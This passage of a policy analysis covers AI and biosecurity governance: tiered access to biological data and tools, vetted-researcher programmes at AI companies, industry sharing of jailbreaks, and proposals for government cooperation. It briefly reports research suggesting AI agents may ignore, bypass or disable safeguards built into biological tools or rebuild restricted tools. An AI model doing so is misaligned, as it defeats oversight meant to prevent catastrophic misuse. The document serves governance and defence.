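Under the data-level scheme, the laboratory would have classified its dataset before starting work, probably as BDL-2, and a committee would have reviewed that decision. Team members would need accredited identities, though the paper does not specify what accreditation involves. They would log in with physical security keys and could then download the data. The provider would keep a record and look for unusual behaviour, such as a researcher copying everything a week before leaving for another job. Unlike BDL-2, BDL-3 would require someone to approve the project itself, and the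 data would have to stay in the secure environment.

The NTI framework rates tools, so the dataset would count as part of any tool the laboratory had trained on it. If the laboratory rated that tool at level 3, the team could use it through an API after a check of its email addresses and affiliation. To obtain the dataset and the rest of the tool, the team would also have to explain why it wanted them, pass a stronger identity check and accept a licence forbidding further sharing.

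At this middle level, the team would have to give its reasons under the NTI scheme, while under the data scheme it would mostly have to identify its members. Once the team has trained its own model, the data controls for BDL-2 do not clearly cover that model, but under the NTI scheme the team would rate it and restrict access if necessary. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, calls the two schemes complementary, and this example supports that view.

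### How AI companies exempt vetted researchers

The same team might ask a general-purpose model for help and trigger its biological filters. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 so that it passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, but it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Work in these fields is often dual-use. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom.

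Companies control access by vetting customers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes its work with the US government to set up their access to Mythos-class models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can now use the company's latest Mythos model.

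OpenAI has separate access routes for its mainline models and for GPT-Rosalind, its more capable model for life sciences. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for the mainline models. Only organisations can apply. They must prove their identity, describe research that fits their mission, and use the access only for work OpenAI approves, such as vaccine development or public health. OpenAI also asks about their channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Organisations given access must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

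These terms do more to guard against insiders than a simple identity check would. They also shift some supervision to the customer, which knows its staff but may not want to report them. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where outside vendors had done the vetting, show the risk of exempting people from filters without supervising them properly.

A company that notices strange behaviour may not know what it means. When Anthropic cut off researchers who had evaded its geographic restrictions, it did not know whether they wanted to build a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Cutting them off was reasonable because they had also hidden the purpose of their work, and a company can require users to be honest without proving that they plan to cause harm.

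### BioTIER's three groups of questions

BioTIER, the benchmark that Marshall and colleagues used to measure refusals, also contains a proposal for graded access. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three groups:

- 249 questions concern the small body of knowledge most relevant to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Developers should remove this material from training data and refuse to discuss it with anyone, except researchers testing whether the removal worked.
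- 149 questions concern dual-use biomedical research, including general methods of virus engineering. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work should get answers.
- 144 questions concern harmless biology, including basic facts about alarming subjects. Everyone should get answers.

The BioTIER benchmark also labels questions about select agents, so a developer could restrict those even for verified scientists. This makes it stricter in one respect than a scheme that checks only the customer, because working for a respectable employer would not give someone access to everything. It would also let ordinary users ask how vaccines work without being verified first.

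Marshall and colleagues identify several practical obstacles to tiered access. Approved users may share their passwords, impostors may fake an affiliation, and institutions differ in how well they supervise research. Proof of identity reveals little about intent. A rejected applicant can also try another company, since only 10 of the questions in the two restricted groups were refused by every model at least seven times in ten attempts.

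### Who pays, and who hears appeals

Small organisations told Carter and Butchello that they worried about the cost of hosting a model, hiring lawyers to write licences and finding staff to check users. US national laboratories were confident they could manage all this. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who follow the framework, and to pay for shared platforms that would check users for many tools at once. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure research environment, with user fees contributing to its running costs.

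Money from funders may not be enough to persuade academics to restrict access to their tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* points out that promotion committees took years to start rewarding researchers for publishing free software, and that most would not value a restricted release in the same way. A young scientist would do extra work for less credit. Universities could fix this cheaply by changing their promotion criteria, though they rarely change them quickly.

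AI companies pay for their own checks, and OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects. But applicants must still fill in forms and maintain the required controls, which is easier for a drug company than for a five-person laboratory.

Bloomfield and colleagues have the most developed plan for appeals. They cite complaints that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and that these decisions are hard to challenge. Under their proposal, scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Carter and Butchello call for transparent and consistent criteria but do not propose an appeals body. OpenAI's terms let the company end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also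 change the terms by posting a new version online.

A company needs to be able to cut off a suspicious ​user immediately. It could still give reasons afterwards and have someone outside the deciding team review the decision. These steps would matter more if scientists came to depend on one company's model, because losing access could then end a project.

### Sharing data in an outbreak

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues suggest that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests this idea against the early months of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using the early data well before the World Health Organization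 declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The restrictions would have had to be lifted before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before a panel had met.

The objection is much stronger for the laboratory measurements than for the genome, which would probably have been BDL-1. GISAID's experience suggests that scientists can register for access and still share sequences quickly. One remedy would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a public health agency declared an outbreak, and let the panel restore them for new data later. Another would be to approve vaccine and diagnostic laboratories in advance, so that they could use restricted data from the first day.

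An automatic exception also has drawbacks. Nobody can recall the data after the emergency ends, and the exception would release detailed information about a dangerous virus when many laboratories were producing it. For a virus that is already spreading, faster vaccines are probably worth that risk. The exception should not extend to more dangerous variants that exist only in a laboratory.

### Small and foreign institutions

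Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people from famous universities. A new institute in Nairobi may have few publications and an unfamiliar website, even if its scientists are excellent. Several of the people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a human rather than an automated system to judge applications. The framework therefore accepts a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. This is fairer, but it also makes it easier for a convincing liar to gain access.

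An API can also make a tool more accessible, because many scientists with permission to download a model could not do much with it. The institute in Nairobi could use a large model through an API without buying powerful computers or employing someone to run it.

Nationality is a harder barrier to overcome than checks on identity and purpose, because a scientist abroad could pass all of those checks and still be excluded. Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research* reports that OpenAI limited the preview to qualified US customers. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the US government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, only selected American organisations benefited at first.

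Data controls could have a similar effect. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, which summarises an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, notes that most data in the higher tiers comes from the United States. American rules alone could therefore achieve a lot, but foreign researchers would depend on American decisions. Some may also distrust a platform run by the US government. One of NTI's interviewees said scientists might fear that identifying themselves would expose their research to funding cuts or intimidation. An international platform might attract more researchers, though governments would have to agree on who ran it.

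### Tools and data already in circulation

Neither scheme can retrieve what is already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues avoid a futile recall by covering only new data.

This makes the schemes less useful against today's models than against future ones. New measurements of viruses are expensive and require skilled staff, so an attacker cannot easily replace a restricted dataset. But existing public data will become more useful if AI models get better at learning from it. Restricting new data therefore delays attackers for an uncertain length of time.

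### What can start now and what needs a statute

Much of this requires no new law. A repository can ask users to register, keep access logs and limit bulk downloads. Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. AI companies can publish their criteria for trusted access and offer an internal appeal.

Journals could make the biggest difference for the least money. Most require authors to make their data and tools openly available, so a scientist who restricts a risky model may struggle to publish the work. *Science* has already published a study on DNA screening by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere who restricted some of their data and tools to approved users. Other journals could accept the same arrangement, as long as reviewers could still examine everything.

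A funder could make managed access a condition of its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH write the first version of the data rules if Congress is slow, as the agency did for research on human subjects. They regard this as a stopgap. Congress could also attach the same checks to any data collection created under the Web of Biological Data Act.

A statute is necessary to bind private laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, that would write classification rules for everyone. They do not want the NIH to make the final decisions, because an agency that funds research may judge its risks too leniently. Congress would also have to fund the secure research environment and give the appeals body power to overrule officials. Because the law would restrict what scientists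 may share, it would probably face a free speech challenge, which is another reason to define the restricted data narrowly.

Making the NTI framework compulsory for developers with no public funding would likewise require a statute. Legislators could start with the few tools at level 4 and require their developers to verify users and keep records. But legislators would first have to decide who assigns the levels, because if developers rated their own tools, they could avoid the law by choosing level 3.

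## Proposals for cooperation between government, academia and industry

A developer that vets its users can confirm that an applicant works at a university, but not whether an intelligence agency has reason to worry about them. The agency may have a file on the applicant without knowing what they have asked an AI model. Several groups have therefore proposed ways for governments, developers, scientists and DNA suppliers to share information. Some of these proposals would place legal duties on AI companies, while others would be voluntary.

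### What each party can see

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise about a fictional extremist group called KILL-9. As Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, the group included trained scientists, posed as a synthetic biology start-up, and used biological AI tools to help engineer a virus. In the scenario, the resulting pandemic killed more than 60 million people.

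Each party might have known something different about such a group. An intelligence agency might have known about its apocalyptic beliefs. DNA suppliers would have seen orders from an unfamiliar start-up, as they would with any new company. If the group had also used a commercial chat model, the developer could have read its questions. None of these facts is very suspicious by itself. A university virologist could have explained how the orders related to the questions, but nobody would have thought to ask one.

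Only a government can search a group's premises or force a company to hand over records, while only the developer can switch off a closed model's filters to find out what the model could do for an attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update to the American commission's plan for biodefence technology, argues that developers need threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards, and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. The Commission compares this to cybersecurity, where companies and governments routinely warn each other about attacks.

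### What rival developers already share

AI developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers:

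- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons

Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards and designing evaluations.

By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use biology prompts, along with datasets for testing them. This work is useful because a jailbreak that defeats one company's model often defeats another's.

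In May, the Frontier Model Forum reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no examples, so outsiders cannot judge whether any biological filter improved much. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so it is hard to know whether or how the Forum enforces it.

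The agreement may also not cover some dangerous customers. Suppose Anthropic closed KILL-9's account because of the group's biology questions. Anthropic could warn OpenAI if the group had tried to jailbreak the model. But if the group had only asked its questions and accepted the refusals, its identity would not clearly fall into any of the agreement's categories, and it could open an account with OpenAI and start again.

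The Forum has commercial uses too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. This could also help security, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But companies probably find it easier to cooperate against a competitor than to tell each other about their own failures.

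The Forum still had six members when its director, Meserole (2026), testified to a House subcommittee in June. They did not include xAI, any Chinese developer or any DNA supplier. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and to build channels to governments as needed.

In October 2026, Britain launched a laboratory for biological risks linked to AI, with about €115 million of public money and support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research (24matins, *OpenAI, Anthropic et DeepMind rejoignent l’effort britannique pour la biosécurité*, 2026). The laboratory is meant to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments, but it has had little time to produce results.

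In June 2026, the United States set up a voluntary review under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The Belfer Center notes that the review covers only cybersecurity. Government testing for biological risk still depends on other voluntary arrangements.

### Agents that use biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two dangers of AI agents that operate specialised biological tools. An agent could help a beginner choose and run a tool that previously required an expert, and it could help an expert combine several tools to design something that would otherwise be impractical.

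The brief also helps explain why one company cannot deal with the problem alone. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a protein-design tool and then sends the result to a DNA supplier. The agent's developer may be able to see the commands the agent gives. The toolmaker may know only that somebody downloaded it. The supplier sees the sequence but not the conversation that led to it.

A filter designed for a chatbot checks one question and answer at a time, so it may miss the danger in a task whose individual steps look harmless. The Forum therefore recommends that developers monitor an agent's use of tools, code and data across the whole task. For riskier work, it suggests limits on access, extra authorisation, activity logs and human review.

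Protections built into the tools are unlikely to be enough. The brief cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. An agent might also rebuild some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open-source software. This would weaken managed access, since vetting a tool's users achieves less if an agent can make a substitute.

The Forum concludes that "no single entity" can manage these risks. Its brief gives developers a shared description of the problem and a list of research to do, but it does not commit any member to a particular safeguard or deadline.

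### How the proposals divide the work

Two of the main proposals come from Harvard's Belfer Center: *Deterrence by Resilience*, a long report of August 2026, and *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a plan for licensed private auditors. The INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), circulated at the United Nations, came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts. The remaining two come from the Munich exercise and from a workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris the same month. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) summarise the workshop in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*.

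| Proposal | Government | AI developers | Universities and other researchers | DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, *Deterrence by Resilience* | Write and enforce safety rules | Test models before release, monitor misuse, report incidents | Report serious safety incidents; follow biosafety rules | Screen customers and orders |
| Belfer Center, *The Dual-Use Frontier* | Define safety outcomes and authorise auditors | Submit to audits | Get approval to buy sensitive equipment | Screen all orders above 50 nucleotides; report customers who fail checks |
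| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Share threat information; invest in testing | Give agencies access to advanced models; strengthen safeguards | No separate task | Keep adapting screening |
| INHR | Require the most important safety tests; name a national contact point | Help to design tests and rules | Develop safety measures, with financial or other incentives | Screen customers and orders |
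| Munich exercise (Severance and colleagues) | Set up institutes to test safeguards | Propose and build safeguards | Develop norms and safeguards for biological tools | Offer a model of self-governance |
| Paris workshop (Attal-Juncqua and colleagues) | Update rules as risks change | Help develop tests and technical safeguards | Report new findings to policymakers | None in the main recommendations |

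*Deterrence by Resilience* proposes the most direct link between company safeguards and law. Under its plan, Congress would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the power to write binding rules on biological risk. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for biological misuse before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. Other evaluators would have to be able to reproduce the tests.

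The rules could also cover models trained with less computing power if they had worrying biological abilities or were trained on biological data. CAISI could then regulate a tool like ESM3, which the American state laws don't cover. The Belfer Center also wants to keep the state laws unless Congress replaces them with a federal standard that protects people at least as well.

Some of the plan could start without Congress. The government could refuse contracts, grants, cloud credits and research partnerships to developers that do not meet basic biosecurity requirements. A company that wanted none of these could ignore the requirements.

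Under the plan for private auditors, the government would set the result a safeguard must achieve, and licensed technical firms would check whether it did. For example, the government might require that a model give novices no significant help with a weapon, and the auditor would choose the tests. This would also tie safeguards to law, though much would depend on the auditors' judgement. Like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, private auditors could adapt quickly but might be lenient to attract customers. *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes giving its government regulator some of the same flexibility through special powers to hire faster and set salaries individually.

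The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asks for investment and voluntary cooperation but does not propose a law requiring developers to test for biological risk. These investments include secure facilities for testing frontier, open-weight and specialised biological models before deployment. Better facilities would help a future regulator, but developers could still decline to use them.

INHR's 20 recommendations fall between these approaches. INHR wants governments to require regular safety evaluations for the most serious risks and to consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. The recommendations are not binding, so they would affect company safeguards only if a government turned them into law.

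Severance and colleagues want national AI institutes to test the safeguards that companies propose. A good result would give the company credible evidence that its safeguards work and might reduce the need for stricter regulation. The plan is mostly voluntary, though participants also suggested that research funders require grantees to comply with biosecurity norms. Participants considered managed access the most promising safeguard for biological tools. Controls on training data got the least support, mainly because so much biological data is already public. But participants said little about data that scientists have yet to create, which the Biosecurity Data Levels would cover.

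Participants in the Munich exercise also praised the DNA industry as a model of self-governance. Many suppliers now want a law to make their competitors screen, which makes the example less encouraging. Two of the 14 listed participants worked for Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, and none worked for a frontier AI developer.

The Paris workshop recommended "if-then" thresholds based on measurable signs of danger, which would work even if nobody could calculate the exact risk. They would coordinate voluntary action unless a legislature wrote them into law. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also argues for setting clear triggers before a crisis and considers voluntary safeguards insufficient. It matters who can change these thresholds, as Anthropic's revisions to its own show.

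### Voluntary sharing and compulsory reports

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and usually depends on trust. An incident report goes from a company to an authority after a particular event, normally because the law requires it.

The Forum thinks companies should share near misses and early warnings mainly through voluntary channels. It worries that very broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with unimportant reports. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator.

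The Belfer Center's proposal would make more incidents reportable. It would require developers, cloud providers and relevant research institutions to report failed safeguards, dangerous capabilities, unauthorised access to sensitive models and evidence of malicious biological misuse. Anthropic would probably have had to report that its contractor platforms had no biological filters for 11 months. Under the Forum's approach, it might have told its rivals, and officials might not have learned of the failure until they read about it months later.

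The Forum is right that reporting every odd conversation would be useless. But its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. A reasonable rule could require reports when a major safeguard fails and leave weaker signals to voluntary sharing. It could also state that sharing a problem with a competitor does not by itself create a duty to report it.

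*Deterrence by Resilience* proposes storing the reports in a secure government database and sending anonymised lessons to Congress. An "AI Safety Fusion Cell" inside CAISI would bring together AI and national security experts from the Commerce, Energy, Defense and health departments and the intelligence agencies. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a similar AI threat fusion centre.

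A fusion cell could connect an intelligence report about KILL-9 with an incident report from a developer. But the cell's listed members all come from government, so developers would need another way to receive warnings. The Belfer Center proposes making biotechnology an official critical infrastructure sector, with permanent arrangements for companies and agencies to exchange threat information. This would partly meet the need, but the arrangements would be of little use here unless they included AI developers.

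The other proposals are less detailed about how information would move. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants agencies and companies to share information with each other, but does not propose a new body to handle it. INHR wants each government to name an official contact for other governments, so that a warning from Beijing, for example, would reach the right office in Washington. Severance and colleagues favour a global platform for sharing good practices and suggest building on NTI's existing AIxBio Global Forum. Such a platform could spread a better testing method, but would be poorly suited to an urgent warning about a named customer.

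### Money and departures

Taxpayers would pay for much of this work. *Deterrence by Resilience* calls for a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience, with its own computers and data, to develop advanced biological AI and study threats continuously. It also proposes tax credits for companies that spend more on safety than the rules require. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants governments, industry and international partners to invest, but does not specify how much each should contribute. INHR suggests incentives for companies and academic laboratories, and encourages investors to make biosecurity training a condition of funding AI start-ups.

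The organisations behind these ideas often depend on donations or on the companies themselves. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, paid for the Munich exercise, and Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, supported INHR's work. The Frontier Model Forum relies on industry support. It has run grant rounds through its AI Safety Fund, and its *Publications* includes a June 2025 announcement on grants for biological risks from AI. Donors can change their priorities and companies can cut their budgets, perhaps when competition makes safety work more important.

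Government money is not very stable either, since Congress decides most agency budgets each year. The Belfer Center proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would provide money for several years and release more automatically in an emergency. But this fund would pay for monitoring and testing for outbreaks, so the office that regulated AI developers would still need its own budget.

The consequences for a developer that wanted to leave would vary greatly between the plans. It could not opt out of the Belfer Center's binding rules while it made covered models, and CAISI could fine it and refer it to other regulators, such as the FTC. If the law required a licensed auditor, a developer could presumably change auditors but could not do without one. A company that stopped meeting the conditions for a tax credit or a government contract would lose the money but could otherwise carry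 on.

A company could leave a purely voluntary arrangement and suffer little more than embarrassment. If OpenAI stopped sharing jailbreaks through the Forum, the other members would lose its future warnings, but OpenAI's staff would still know what they had learned from the others. A government could leave an international platform just as easily. INHR's recommendations lack even voluntary members, because experts joined the working group as individuals and governments have promised nothing.

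Relying on goodwill is less of a problem when sharing information helps everyone involved. Companies have good reasons to share a jailbreak that threatens all their models, but much weaker reasons to reveal a dangerous capability that might delay a launch, even though that is the information a regulator would most want.

### Secrecy, antitrust and liability

Governments classify much of what they know about people trying to make biological weapons. An agency may be unable to tell a developer which group it fears without revealing an informant. If it removes the sensitive details, it may be able to tell the developer only that some people want to misuse biology, which the developer already knows. Security clearances for a few company employees would help, but those employees might then be unable to explain to their colleagues why a filter needs to change.

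Companies also have reasons for secrecy, since a full description of a failed safeguard could help an attacker or a competitor. The Forum has built a confidential system for exchanging such material and plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. However, the public cannot check whether members share information that would embarrass them.

Sharing information about customers raises a separate privacy problem. If one company wrongly reported a virologist and all its competitors closed the scientist's accounts, the scientist could lose access to every leading model without knowing why. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues recommend methods that protect privacy. For example, companies could compare coded account details and reveal a name only if there was a match and a serious reason to investigate. The companies would also need to give the virologist a way to correct the mistake.

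Antitrust law is another worry because it restricts agreements between competitors. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to create an antitrust problem, but agreeing with that rival to delay both companies' next models until they have fixed it is much riskier, since customers would have fewer products to choose from. The Forum's narrow list of permitted uses is partly a response to this risk. But a joint delay might sometimes be the best protection against a dangerous biological capability, and it would avoid the collective action problem of pausing alone. A statute could permit such an agreement under government supervision.

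Liability can also discourage companies from asking for information. Suppose a competitor warns a developer that a trick defeats biological filters. If the developer does nothing and an attacker later uses the trick, victims can argue that the developer knew about the danger. A lawyer might therefore prefer not to receive the warning, although most safety staff would want it.

In 2015 Congress protected companies from some antitrust claims and lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats. A similar law for biological threats could protect companies for sharing warnings but not for ignoring them. The Belfer Center suggests broader "safe harbors", which would reduce liability for developers that exceed the basic requirements and prove it through measures such as independent audits. These would reward good safeguards, but an audit that was too easy to pass would also shield careless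 companies. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* calls for insurers, lawyers and biosecurity experts to work out together who should be responsible for harm.

### African and other lower-income countries

The countries with the least protection against a pandemic have had little say in these proposals. None of the 14 listed participants in the Munich exercise, for example, represented an African institution. In the exercise's model, Africa had 3.1 ventilators per 100,000 people and the Americas had 21.5. The fictional virus left one patient in ten unable to breathe without a ventilator, and many Africans would therefore have died of an illness that a better-equipped hospital could have treated.

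The other meetings were not much more representative. The Paris workshop drew its participants from "advanced industrial economies". INHR's dialogue included experts from 13 countries, among them China, India and Russia, but none from Africa or Latin America. Of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations, only one, a centre with offices in Guinea and Switzerland, had a base in Africa. The dialogue is open to more countries, which is welcome, but those that join would still need money for flights and staff time.

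Some recommendations would build this imbalance into new institutions. Severance and colleagues propose AI safety institutes for governments that have AI investments or a domestic AI industry, and want those institutes to take part in the global platform. A country with neither might have no institute to represent it. The report does raise the need for fair access to biological tools, but access alone would not give such a country a say in who may use them.

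Wider participation would also improve the safeguards. Biological AI tools come from dozens of countries, and a group like KILL-9 could work wherever the authorities were least likely to notice. An AI filter tested mainly in English may also miss a dangerous request in Hausa or Amharic. In July 2026, the Forum published a brief on multilingual safety tests, and African biologists could help write and check such tests.

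Appointing INHR's national contact points could be a cheap first step, because a country does not need an AI industry to do it. A health ministry could serve as the contact point, or the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention could serve several countries that lack staff. Rich governments and AI companies could pay for the training. The contact points would need to receive warnings early and vote on the platform's recommendations, because otherwise they would mostly receive instructions written by others.
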